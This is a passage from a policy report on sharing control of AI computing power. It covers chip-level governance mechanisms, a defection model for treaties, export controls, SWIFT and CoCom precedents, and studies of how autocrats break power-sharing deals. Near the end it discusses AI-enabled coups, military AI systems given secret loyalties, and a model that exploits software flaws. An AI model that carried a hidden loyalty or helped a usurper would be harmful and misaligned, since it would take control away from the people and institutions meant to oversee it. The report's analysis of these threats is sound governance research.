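Dalrymple's original design went further. It would have restricted what later updates could contain, for example by forbidding any rule that makes chips report to a government. Enforcing this would require a permanent software layer on the device to check each update and reject forbidden ones.

To write that layer, engineers would need to define terms such as "backdoor" or "reporting to a government" exactly, in a language flexible enough for rules nobody has thought of yet. Because the layer could not change, they would have to get it right the first time. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for early versions. They add that states with the power to write the rules might not choose to limit themselves.

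A simpler version would let the rules become looser but never stricter. Designers could do this by making updates optional, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Governments then couldn't add surveillance later, but they also couldn't add a needed restriction or make owners fix a fault that let them do too much. The first rules would therefore have to be very strict, perhaps banning all large computations except those on an approved list. Aarne and Petrie can imagine states accepting this after a serious AI accident, when everyone agreed that the danger was real but nobody knew how large it was.

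### Binding rules or proof of compliance?

The states could instead use the same devices only to prove what each chip has done, without having the chips enforce the rules. A developer could then train a forbidden model at any time, but could not prove that it had complied. The other states would have to respond by other means, such as imposing sanctions or abandoning the limits themselves.

Proof alone gives governments no new power over what chips can do, which makes it easier to accept. But it is weaker against a state that hides chips, because that state could report some missing and use them in secret. If the agreement collapsed, every state would also have a large stock of unrestricted chips it could immediately use for forbidden work.

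Binding rules would still restrict chips that went missing. No state could quit overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone. This gives smaller states a promise that might outlast a change of government in Washington or Beijing. The promise would weaken over time, though, because a country able to make its own chips could gradually replace the restricted ones with unrestricted ones.

### When would a state break the agreement?

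Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to estimate when an agreement would hold. Each state values the agreement at 1. If a state breaks it, the other notices and an unrestricted race begins. The race may end in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one state wins and the other gets 0. A state does better by keeping the agreement if

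value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to break wins < 1.

They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. Multiplying the value of winning by the chance of avoiding catastrophe then gives at most 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. Since 1 ÷ 1.35 is 0.74, the agreement holds as long as a state that breaks it first would have less than a 74% chance of winning. The main text rounds this to 75%, but at 75% breaking the agreement would be very slightly better than keeping it, because 1.35 × 0.75 is 1.01.

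| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Agreement holds if the first to break has less than this chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 89% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The value of winning makes the largest difference. If it is above about 2.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement fails even when breaking it first brings no advantage and the race is even. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a middle figure. A state that cared little about gaining more than it already had would put the value near 1, while a state that always wanted more territory and resources would put it between 2 and 10. The second kind of state would need to fear a catastrophe much more. At a value of 2, the chance of catastrophe would have to rise to about a third to bring the threshold back to roughly 75%.

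The 10% figure is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie assume the danger would be greater in an uncontrolled race. But the model depends only on what the leaders of the two states believe, and they may not share the researchers' fears.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe exceeds one third, the model implies that no advantage would make breaking the agreement worthwhile. (The paper gives a different formula for this threshold, which does not follow from the paper's inequality.) Aarne and Petrie concede that this conclusion is unrealistic, because a state certain of winning could slow down and make the race safer.

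Another assumption, that losing to a rival is as bad as nuclear war, makes agreements look more stable than they are. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat to nuclear war. If losing were worth 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, the original 74% threshold would fall to 68%.

The same calculation applies to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would get 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 by staying out. It would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the others made the agreement worth at least 8% more to it. The state that is behind would have to offer this early, while it still had something to give.

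### One state escapes the rules

The model also helps compare binding rules with proof of compliance. If states rely on proof and one is caught cheating, the other can start racing at once, so the cheater's chance of winning may be little more than 50%. That gives a value of 0.68 for breaking the agreement. If the rules are binding and one state escapes them, the rules still restrict the other state's chips. If that raised the escaping state's chance of winning to 90%, the value of breaking the agreement would be 1.22. Binding rules probably make escape much rarer, but they also make it more rewarding.

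In the worst case, one state finds a way to free a large number of its own chips from the rules. The others discover this and want to repair the fault or lift the limits on their own chips, but either step needs every approver's signature, and the first state refuses to sign. The other states' chips stay restricted if those states can extend the current rules, and stop working if they cannot. They could build unrestricted chips, but that takes time, and meanwhile they might take drastic action to stop their rival.

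If one state escaped the controls, the veto meant to protect each state from the rest would give that state something close to sole control. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. A k-of-n rule would let the others act without the state that escaped, but a majority could then turn on one member.

Because of this danger, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement relying on proof would probably be more stable, if it reduced the risks enough while everyone complied. They make an exception if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. A large lead might take months to build, but the argument weakens the faster AI can speed up its own development.

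Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which owners voluntarily bind their chips to rules that even they cannot lift for a fixed period. Other states can check that the commitment exists. The rules expire at the end of the period unless the owner renews them. If one state escaped its rules, the others could let their own commitments lapse, so its advantage would last at most until the end of the period. The drawback is that any state can leave by not renewing. States could promise to renew well before the deadline, so that a missed renewal would give the others some warning.

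### What exists and what still needs research

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each was to being used. Ansari made the ratings alone from published work, without a panel of experts, and secret projects may be further ahead.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Usable now | Nuclear inspectors already do similar work |
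| Checking roughly where a chip is | Near-term with software; research needed for strong protection against tampering | Some Nvidia chips already have suitable security features |
| Proving which software a chip runs | Near-term for commercial use; research needed against hostile states | Exists on Nvidia's H100 chip |
| FlexHEG receipts and proofs | Research needed | Designs only |
| Chips that stop without a renewed licence | Research needed | A detailed circuit design |
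| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | No prototype |

The last row is closest to shared control. Requiring several signatures on a digital message is routine, as cryptocurrency wallets show, but nobody has built a system that applies this to a large training run. Ansari lists unanswered questions about who keeps the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not reply.

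Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, which may help identify the type of work the chip is doing. This is useful, but the prototype is still far from a sealed device that enforces rules.

Several existing technologies could help. The H100 accepts only firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) signed by its manufacturer, and it can prove what it is running. These features protect cloud customers' data but do not defend the chip against physical attack by its owner. As of April 2026, the proofs also did not cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all the largest training runs. IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices that destroy their secrets when someone tampers with them. In 2025 four such devices held the highest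 American security certification, and nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. AI chips give off much more heat than these devices, so engineers would have to redesign the protective enclosure to cool them.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the device into new AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work, for a total of about four to eight years from when a manufacturer starts. They had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. Replacing an existing part, such as the network card that links servers, would be faster and might not need the chipmaker's help. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems.

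Ansari cites a similar estimate of about five and a half to eight years. He guesses that a few manufacturers will continue to dominate advanced chipmaking until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Work that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, so a delay of a few years could miss the opportunity. Both estimates are rough guesses.

An agreement based on proof of compliance needs less security than one based on binding rules. For proof, tampering only has to leave visible traces, which seals, cameras and inspections can provide fairly soon. Binding rules need a case that disables the chip before an attacker gets past the guarantee processor. Governments that wanted an agreement in the next few years would therefore have to start with proof of compliance, even if they preferred binding rules.

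## Who can cut off computing power today, and could that power be shared?

Anyone who wants to cut off a rival's computing power today has to refuse an export licence, turn down an order or close a cloud account. The US government has the widest power to do this. A few allied governments and a handful of American companies can each do part of it, but no international body can do any of it. No chip on sale today requires several governments to approve its rules.

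### Why compute is easier to control than software

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the board members' own views and not the UN's, explains why tracking compute is a good way to check on AI developers. Developers need enormous amounts of it, inspectors can measure it, and large data centres are hard to hide. Sellers can also withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.

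Belfield estimated in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

Few companies can supply such chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

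The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country that loses its supply of new chips falls behind quickly. If a country with 10% of the total got no new chips while everyone else's compute kept growing at that rate, its share would drop to about 3% after one year and 1% after two.

### Cheaper training, smuggling and rented chips

Any fixed limit on computing power weakens as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^25 calculations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years.

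This weakens control over training more than control over use. A company or government that wanted millions of AI workers would still need a great many chips to run them, even if training the model had taken little computing power.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains with one based on reports about sellers inside China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, and the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

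An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations per second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that speed. By a rough calculation, all 660,000 chips in one place could complete a run of 10^27 calculations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, in about six weeks. A tenth of them would need more than a year. Smuggled chips go to many separate buyers, so the smaller cluster is more realistic, but a government might be able to collect them.

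China also makes its own chips, though not many. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Without foreign memory, the share could be around 1% by 2028.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not show who uses it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those estimates are based on where the chips are, so China's share excludes any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

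### How the United States uses its power

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip sales almost everywhere and for exports of some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

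The US government then loosened some controls and tightened others. It agreed to large sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and in December it approved some advanced chips for customers in China, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed over whether such sales had ever been legal without one.

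The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented chips. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold equals about 750 H100s. This is tiny by the standards of leading developers. Chips already abroad can need a new licence if their owner starts renting them to such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

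The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It cancels the Diffusion Rule, including, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, the controls on exporting model weights. The American system now relies almost entirely on controlling hardware.

None of those countries had a vote on the rule. The Commerce Department bureau BIS issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Congress had no vote either. The Commerce Department can allow or block advanced chip exports without Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In practice the president holds this power and can tighten or loosen the rules within weeks.

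### What allied governments can stop

The United States also controls many chips that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over foreign goods made with certain American technology or equipment, so a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre can need a US licence.

Other governments have their own export laws. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. Taiwan put Huawei on its own export control list in June 2025. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, and did not fully reverse this until 2023.

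No country can make a leading AI chip alone, so each of the main supplier countries has something close to a veto over the production of new ones. The veto is hard to use. If Taiwan stopped exporting advanced chips, it would ruin its largest company and anger the country it relies on for defence. The Netherlands could stop all sales of its chipmaking machines, but existing factories would keep working, at least until their machines needed repairs. Only the United States can easily cut off one foreign customer while supplying the rest.

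China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, so it can retaliate and make an American cut-off expensive, even though it cannot produce the missing chips. In October 2025 it announced that foreign goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence, a rule much like the American one. It suspended the rule for a year in November, after Trump and Xi reached a trade deal.

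### What the cloud companies can stop

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from these companies and a few others (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

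A cloud company can cut off a customer much faster than a government can stop a country's chip supply. In September 2025 Microsoft decided on its own to disable some storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after press reports that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

A developer that rents from several companies could survive losing one of them, though moving large training runs would take time. There is capacity to move to because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Cutting off a leading developer completely would therefore take several cloud companies acting together, or a government that could give orders to all of them.

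The US government's authority to cut off computing power is less clear when the target is American. Export licences do not apply to a company that trains models in Virginia for American customers. The government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but that action covered only one model and left Anthropic's computers running. American controls are therefore much better suited to stopping a Chinese developer than to restraining an American executive, and they do not restrain the president.

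| Holder | What it can stop alone | How soon the target would feel it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Most sales of advanced chips abroad, and large rentals to Chinese companies | Months for sales, sooner for rentals | Smuggling, Chinese chips |
| Taiwan | Most new leading chips | Weeks to months | Factories elsewhere, after years of building |
| Netherlands | New ASML machines, and repairs | Months to years | Machines already in place |
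| South Korea | Most high-speed memory | Months | Micron, stockpiles |
| Japan | Some chipmaking tools and chemicals | Months | Stockpiles, other suppliers |
| A large cloud company | Its own customers' access | Hours | Another cloud company |

### SWIFT: many owners, one dominant state

Many countries could share this power by owning the compute together. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, shows what joint ownership can and cannot do. It is a Belgian company owned by its member banks, and more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use it. The six countries with the largest holdings can propose two directors each, the next ten one each, and all the others together three, so no country comes near a majority of the 25 seats.

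After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT's data centre in the United States. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then opened a data centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe could stay there, and in 2010 the EU and the United States agreed on terms for further American access.

In early 2012 a US Senate committee backed a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. In March the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect them, and SWIFT cut off about 30. The EU also wanted to pressure Iran, so this episode does not show whether the US or the EU would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

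The US and the EU disagreed in 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran. The EU stayed in the deal and forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. The US treasury secretary warned that SWIFT could face sanctions. SWIFT, a European company with an international board, then followed American policy against the EU's wishes. In November it suspended several Iranian banks, a step it called regrettable.

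The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain such cases in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks tend to develop hubs because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through or to shut out a rival. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use this power, which is partly why Europe made less use of SWIFT than the United States did.

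The events of 2018 complicate the argument a little. Belgium, not the United States, had legal authority over SWIFT, but the banks that owned SWIFT needed access to the dollar, and the United States controlled that access. A shared hub is less independent when its owners also depend on a hub that one country controls.

A jointly owned data centre, such as those in Abecassis and colleagues' plan for mid-sized economies, would have the same weakness, because the US government could refuse to license the next delivery of chips. But the chips the centre already owned would keep working, a protection that SWIFT's members lacked.

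Europe and the United States together disconnected seven Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. They left out the banks that handled most payments for Russian gas, which several European countries still needed. Joint decisions are likely to be narrower than those the United States makes alone. Cut-offs also encourage countries to build alternatives. Russia and China both have their own payment systems, although far fewer banks use them.

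### Proposals for a pause button and joint checks

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size. It would combine limits built into chips, a registry that tracks chips and their buyers, and laws on exports and production. Governments would set the rules, block violations, and then audit the results, much as tax authorities withhold tax from wages and check the accounts later.

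Regulatory proposals often set limits of 10^25 calculations for a training run and 10^20 calculations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at its limit would reach the training-run limit in about 28 hours. Regulators would therefore have to count the calculations each cluster performs, not just know its size.

An expert panel would revise the limits as training became cheaper, and regulators would have the power to change them quickly. Whoever appoints the panel would then hold much of the power to change the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues write of "policymakers" pressing the button, and the mechanism would work equally well for one government or fifty. To share control, a treaty would also have to specify whose consent is needed to start a pause and whose is needed to end it.

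The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter system, in which a developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the compute. If the notice goes only to the home government, other countries gain nothing. An international body would know about the run, but it could not stop it unless developers also needed a licence. Developers could also avoid the requirement by renting compute in a country outside the system.

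The same brief mentions neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. These come closer to shared control, since each state could have its own guards and engineers on site, but that control would cover only the work that states chose to do there. The brief also reports expert estimates for building checks into chips, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

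### The American bills of 2026

By early December 2026, the final negotiators had agreed to include three bills in the annual US defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None was yet law.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sold abroad, by location or by inventory. The tracking information would go to the US government. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department a year to do this. The department must consult three other departments but does not need their consent. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which would give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Nvidia already plans to require some foreign cloud companies to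 run software that tracks its chips for US audits.

Under the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. The administration would then impose controls on foreign companies under American law, even if an ally refused to agree. Allies could therefore bargain over the controls but not veto them.

The AI Overwatch Act would share some power within the United States. It would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. As introduced in the House, it would also give Congress 30 days to stop certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). If Congress did nothing, the licence would go ahead. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.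 If all senators voted, 34 could save a licence the president wanted.

### An export veto that allies once shared

The United States and its allies once made export decisions jointly. From 1950 to 1994, a committee called CoCom kept lists of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a sensitive item on the lists needed every other member to agree, so even a small member could block an American sale.

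CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors, and it depended on members to report their own companies' sales honestly. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, after describing them falsely to Japan's licensing officials. As at Urenco, members could not veto a transfer that nobody had submitted for approval. Tracking where chips go would help, provided that every member could see the data.

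The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, gives no member a veto over another's exports. It updates its control lists by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. Since the invasion of Ukraine, several Western members have introduced controls on advanced chips and quantum computers outside the arrangement.

A CoCom for AI chips could include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and require three of the five to approve any very large sale. The four allies would gain a say over where the chips go, and Washington could no longer reward or punish a customer alone. Washington would have little reason to accept this while its own rules already apply to factories in the other four countries. The allies' best way to persuade it would be to jointly threaten to withhold supplies, which MacAskill also considers.

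## Do power-sharing arrangements survive a leader who wants sole control?

A joint veto over chip exports would bind Washington only while its allies could make it regret ignoring them. Power-sharing between dictators and the allies who help them rule has the same weakness, and political scientists have counted how often each side wins. Their data come from dictatorships and fragile democracies, so the percentages are a poor guide to an AI company or a consortium, though the explanations for them are more useful.

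### How dictators lose power

Svolik, a political scientist, argues that every dictator faces two conflicts, one with the people he rules and one with the elites who share power with him. The elites are more dangerous. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

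Official rules did little to determine who led dictatorships. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report from the same research that about two-thirds of leadership changes broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

A leader can also become too powerful for his allies to restrain. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat still works in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but in an established one the dictator has gained so much power that his allies can no longer threaten him credibly.

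These figures count the leaders who fell, but not those whom the threat of a coup kept from breaking an agreement. Threatening a coup is also an unreliable way to enforce an agreement, because about half of attempts fail. Between 1950 and 2014, there were 236 successful coups and 235 failed ones in dictatorships.

### Which institutions bind a ruler

Most dictatorships have institutions that look like shared control. From 1946 to 2008, dictators had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, according to Meng's 2020 book *Constraining Dictatorship*. Even so, 44% of leadership changes were not peaceful.

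Meng compares Tanzania with Guinea, which both had a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule after independence. Guinea's president, Sekou Touré, often left the post of defence minister empty or replaced its holder within a few years. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession, and it abolished the party, the legislature and the constitution. Tanzania's constitution names the vice president as successor, and its presidents have rarely replaced their vice presidents. The country has changed presidents peacefully four times.

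Meng concludes that a rule binds a leader only if it gives real power to someone else. A vice president who keeps the job for years can build support, and others know whom to rally around if the president breaks his promises. By this standard, an AI company's safety committee needs its own staff, its own access to the systems and a chair whom the chief executive can't keep replacing. Without these, it resembles Guinea's legislature, which existed to endorse what the president sent it.

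The main data in Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* cover 46 sub-Saharan African countries from independence to 2010. In a review of the book, Wescott (2021) reports that regimes with constitutional succession rules and stable senior posts lasted longer, had fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to change leaders peacefully. Term limits mattered much less, because they don't name an heir.

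It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two groups the rules cause. Meng's own theory is that leaders accept limits when their rivals are already strong, and that strong leaders avoid them. Some of the difference may therefore come from the rivals' strength rather than the rules. Dictators may also wait until they feel safe before they appoint a deputy, in which case the calm came before the appointment. And a regime that lasts does not necessarily treat its people well.

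Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that a succession rule has to let the old leader leave safely as well as let the new one take over. A president or chief executive who expects prison or ruin after leaving has much more reason to hold on, but proposals for shared control of AI focus more on how to remove a leader than on how to make leaving bearable.

### Power-sharing in democracies

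In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) studied which kinds of power-sharing help democracies survive. They combined data on 19 institutions in 180 countries into three measures. "Inclusive" power-sharing gives rival groups reserved offices, seats or vetoes inside the government. "Dispersive" power-sharing gives powers to regions. "Constraining" power-sharing limits what any government can do, for example through independent courts and a ban on serving soldiers sitting in the legislature. They estimated whether each democracy between 1975 and 2015 would still be a democracy five years later.

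Across all democracies, only constraining power-sharing improved the chance of survival. The average five-year chance was 95.1%. With one standard deviation more constraining power-sharing, a moderately large difference between countries, it rose to 97.5%, which cut the risk of breakdown by about half. Inclusive power-sharing helped only in countries that had recently had a civil war, and dispersive power-sharing did harm in those countries.

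The result is different for self-coups, the kind of breakdown that matters most here, in which a leader already in office removes the remaining checks. Graham and colleagues cite an estimate that self-coups caused 38% of democratic breakdowns between 1950 and 2004, and military coups caused half. Inclusive power-sharing protected against self-coups. The estimated effect of constraining power-sharing was also protective, but too uncertain to distinguish from chance. This kind worked mainly against military coups and violent protest.

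This may be because a rival faction inside the cabinet can see what the leader is doing and obstruct it, while a court has to wait for a case and then rely on others to carry out its ruling. Both results about self-coups are tentative, because only 37 democracies broke down in the period and splitting them into three types leaves few cases of each.

Graham and colleagues relied mostly on written rules, which some governments ignore. Countries also don't adopt constitutions at random. The researchers dealt with this problem as well as such a study can, by adding controls and by using colonial history and geography to predict which institutions a country would have. Their yes-or-no measure of democracy misses slow decline. They mention that democracy had eroded in Hungary, Poland and Turkey, but list these countries separately from the 37 breakdowns.

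### Why some bargains hold

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) say in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a deal shares power only if it both shares the benefits of ruling and shifts power so that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. They call a deal without that shift a pure transfer. Saudi Arabia's rulers, for example, give citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give citizens no way to enforce the arrangement. The 10% of equity that MacAskill's proposed AGI project would reserve for countries in good standing looks much the same, because the project could stop paying whenever it no longer needed their cooperation.

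Allies who can enforce a deal by force can also overthrow the ruler. Meng and colleagues therefore expect a ruler to share power only if the allies could punish a refusal, if they would restrain themselves once they had power, and if the ruler could accept having less. The same problem would come up in a consortium. A partner government with its own copy of the weights could keep running the model if the host tried to cut it off, but it could also use the copy to build a rival, so the host would hesitate to hand it over.

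In these studies, a bargain holds when the other parties can detect a breach, act together and hurt the leader. Acting together is often the hardest of the three, because nobody wants to resist alone. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson tells Filan how the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains military coups. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a bloodbath, so plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Sometimes they call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others agree.

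### How small breaches add up

A leader who breaks an agreement in one step gives everyone else a reason to resist at the same time. A leader who takes control gradually can avoid this. Suppose full control of a project is worth 100, and a leader and a group of partners start with 50 each. If the partners resist together, their chance of winning everything equals their current share, and they lose 20 by fighting.

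If the leader tried to take everything at once, the partners would fight, because fighting would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to them and giving in would leave them with nothing. Now suppose the leader takes 10 at a time.

| Step | Partners' share before it | Worth of accepting | Worth of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
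| 5 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The partners mistakenly treat each step as the last, so accepting always seems better than resisting, and after five steps the leader has everything. If they realised where the steps were leading, they would compare resisting with ending up with nothing, and resisting would be worth it at any of the first three steps but not from the fourth onwards.

During his rise in the 1920s, Stalin joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. Each time, most of the Soviet leaders went along with removing their colleagues.

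In an AI consortium, the host country might withhold one week of usage logs for a military project. A few months later it might replace the foreign engineers on the night shift, and then start a training run while a vote on it is still pending. No partner is likely to respond to a week of missing logs by halting chip shipments, because doing so would be very costly for its own industry.

Making it easier for the partners to respond would help more than making the response harsher. If they lost 5 by resisting instead of 20, they would immediately resist a loss of 10, since resisting would be worth 45 and accepting 40. The leader would have to take less than 5 at a time, which means more than ten steps and more chances for somebody to notice the pattern. The parties could agree in advance that any missing log automatically suspends the host's next licence, so that nobody has to organise a response.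 The mechanism for restoring sanctions on Iran worked roughly like this.

### What changes when AI does the work

Davidson's central claim is that power-sharing depends on others being able to hurt the leader. He gives the example of a military government in Ghana that gave up power because much of society was unhappy with it and the country couldn't function without people's cooperation. OpenAI's employees had the same kind of leverage when the board dismissed Sam Altman, and they used it to bring him back. Sufficiently capable AI could replace people who stop cooperating.

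If Davidson is right, the studies above are weaker evidence about the future than they look. Every ruler in them needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so the data don't show how courts, cabinets or succession rules work under a leader who doesn't need these people. A court's ruling, for instance, restrains a president partly because officials and soldiers would rather obey the court than break the law.

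The loss of leverage would probably come in stages, because AI that works on a computer could replace analysts, programmers and many officials well before robots could replace soldiers and police. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 with mass production, but they say that robots that can match people at every task still need significant technical progress. Until then, a leader who lost the army would be in serious trouble.

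A usurper doesn't have to replace everyone, though. In the interview with Filan, Davidson says that 10% of military AI systems with a secret loyalty might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A usurper would therefore want robots to do nothing by default when they can't tell which side is lawful, even though that setting sounds cautious.

Some commentators in 2026 thought that AI with strong hacking abilities had brought the danger closer, because fewer people might be needed for a coup. They pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. A small group with such a model might disable communications or military systems at a critical moment without replacing any workforce. This seems right, but causing disruption is much easier than governing afterwards, and the group would still have to face the army unless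 it could persuade soldiers that it had won.

The same commentators thought Anthropic's response was sensible but saw a risk in it. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access to selected companies that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix flaws first. This protects much infrastructure from hackers, but it also lets one private company decide who can defend themselves, and anyone planning a coup would have a strong reason to infiltrate or pressure that company.

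### What could still hurt a leader

Some sources of leverage don't depend on anyone's labour. Each works against some leaders better than others.

Control over the supply of chips is the most concrete check on a leader who wants sole control. But a cut-off takes months to have much effect because existing chips keep working, and the leader only has to hold out long enough to take over at home. The United States also controls most of the supply, so chips are a poor way to restrain an American president.

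Other states could refuse to recognise a usurper, impose sanctions or threaten war. Davidson and colleagues note that if coup leaders control only one state, outsiders could prevent them from making their rule permanent. But they add that a country far ahead in AI might dominate all the others, leaving no outsiders able to help. The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent, because Britain gave up its veto over American use of nuclear weapons when it needed American money.

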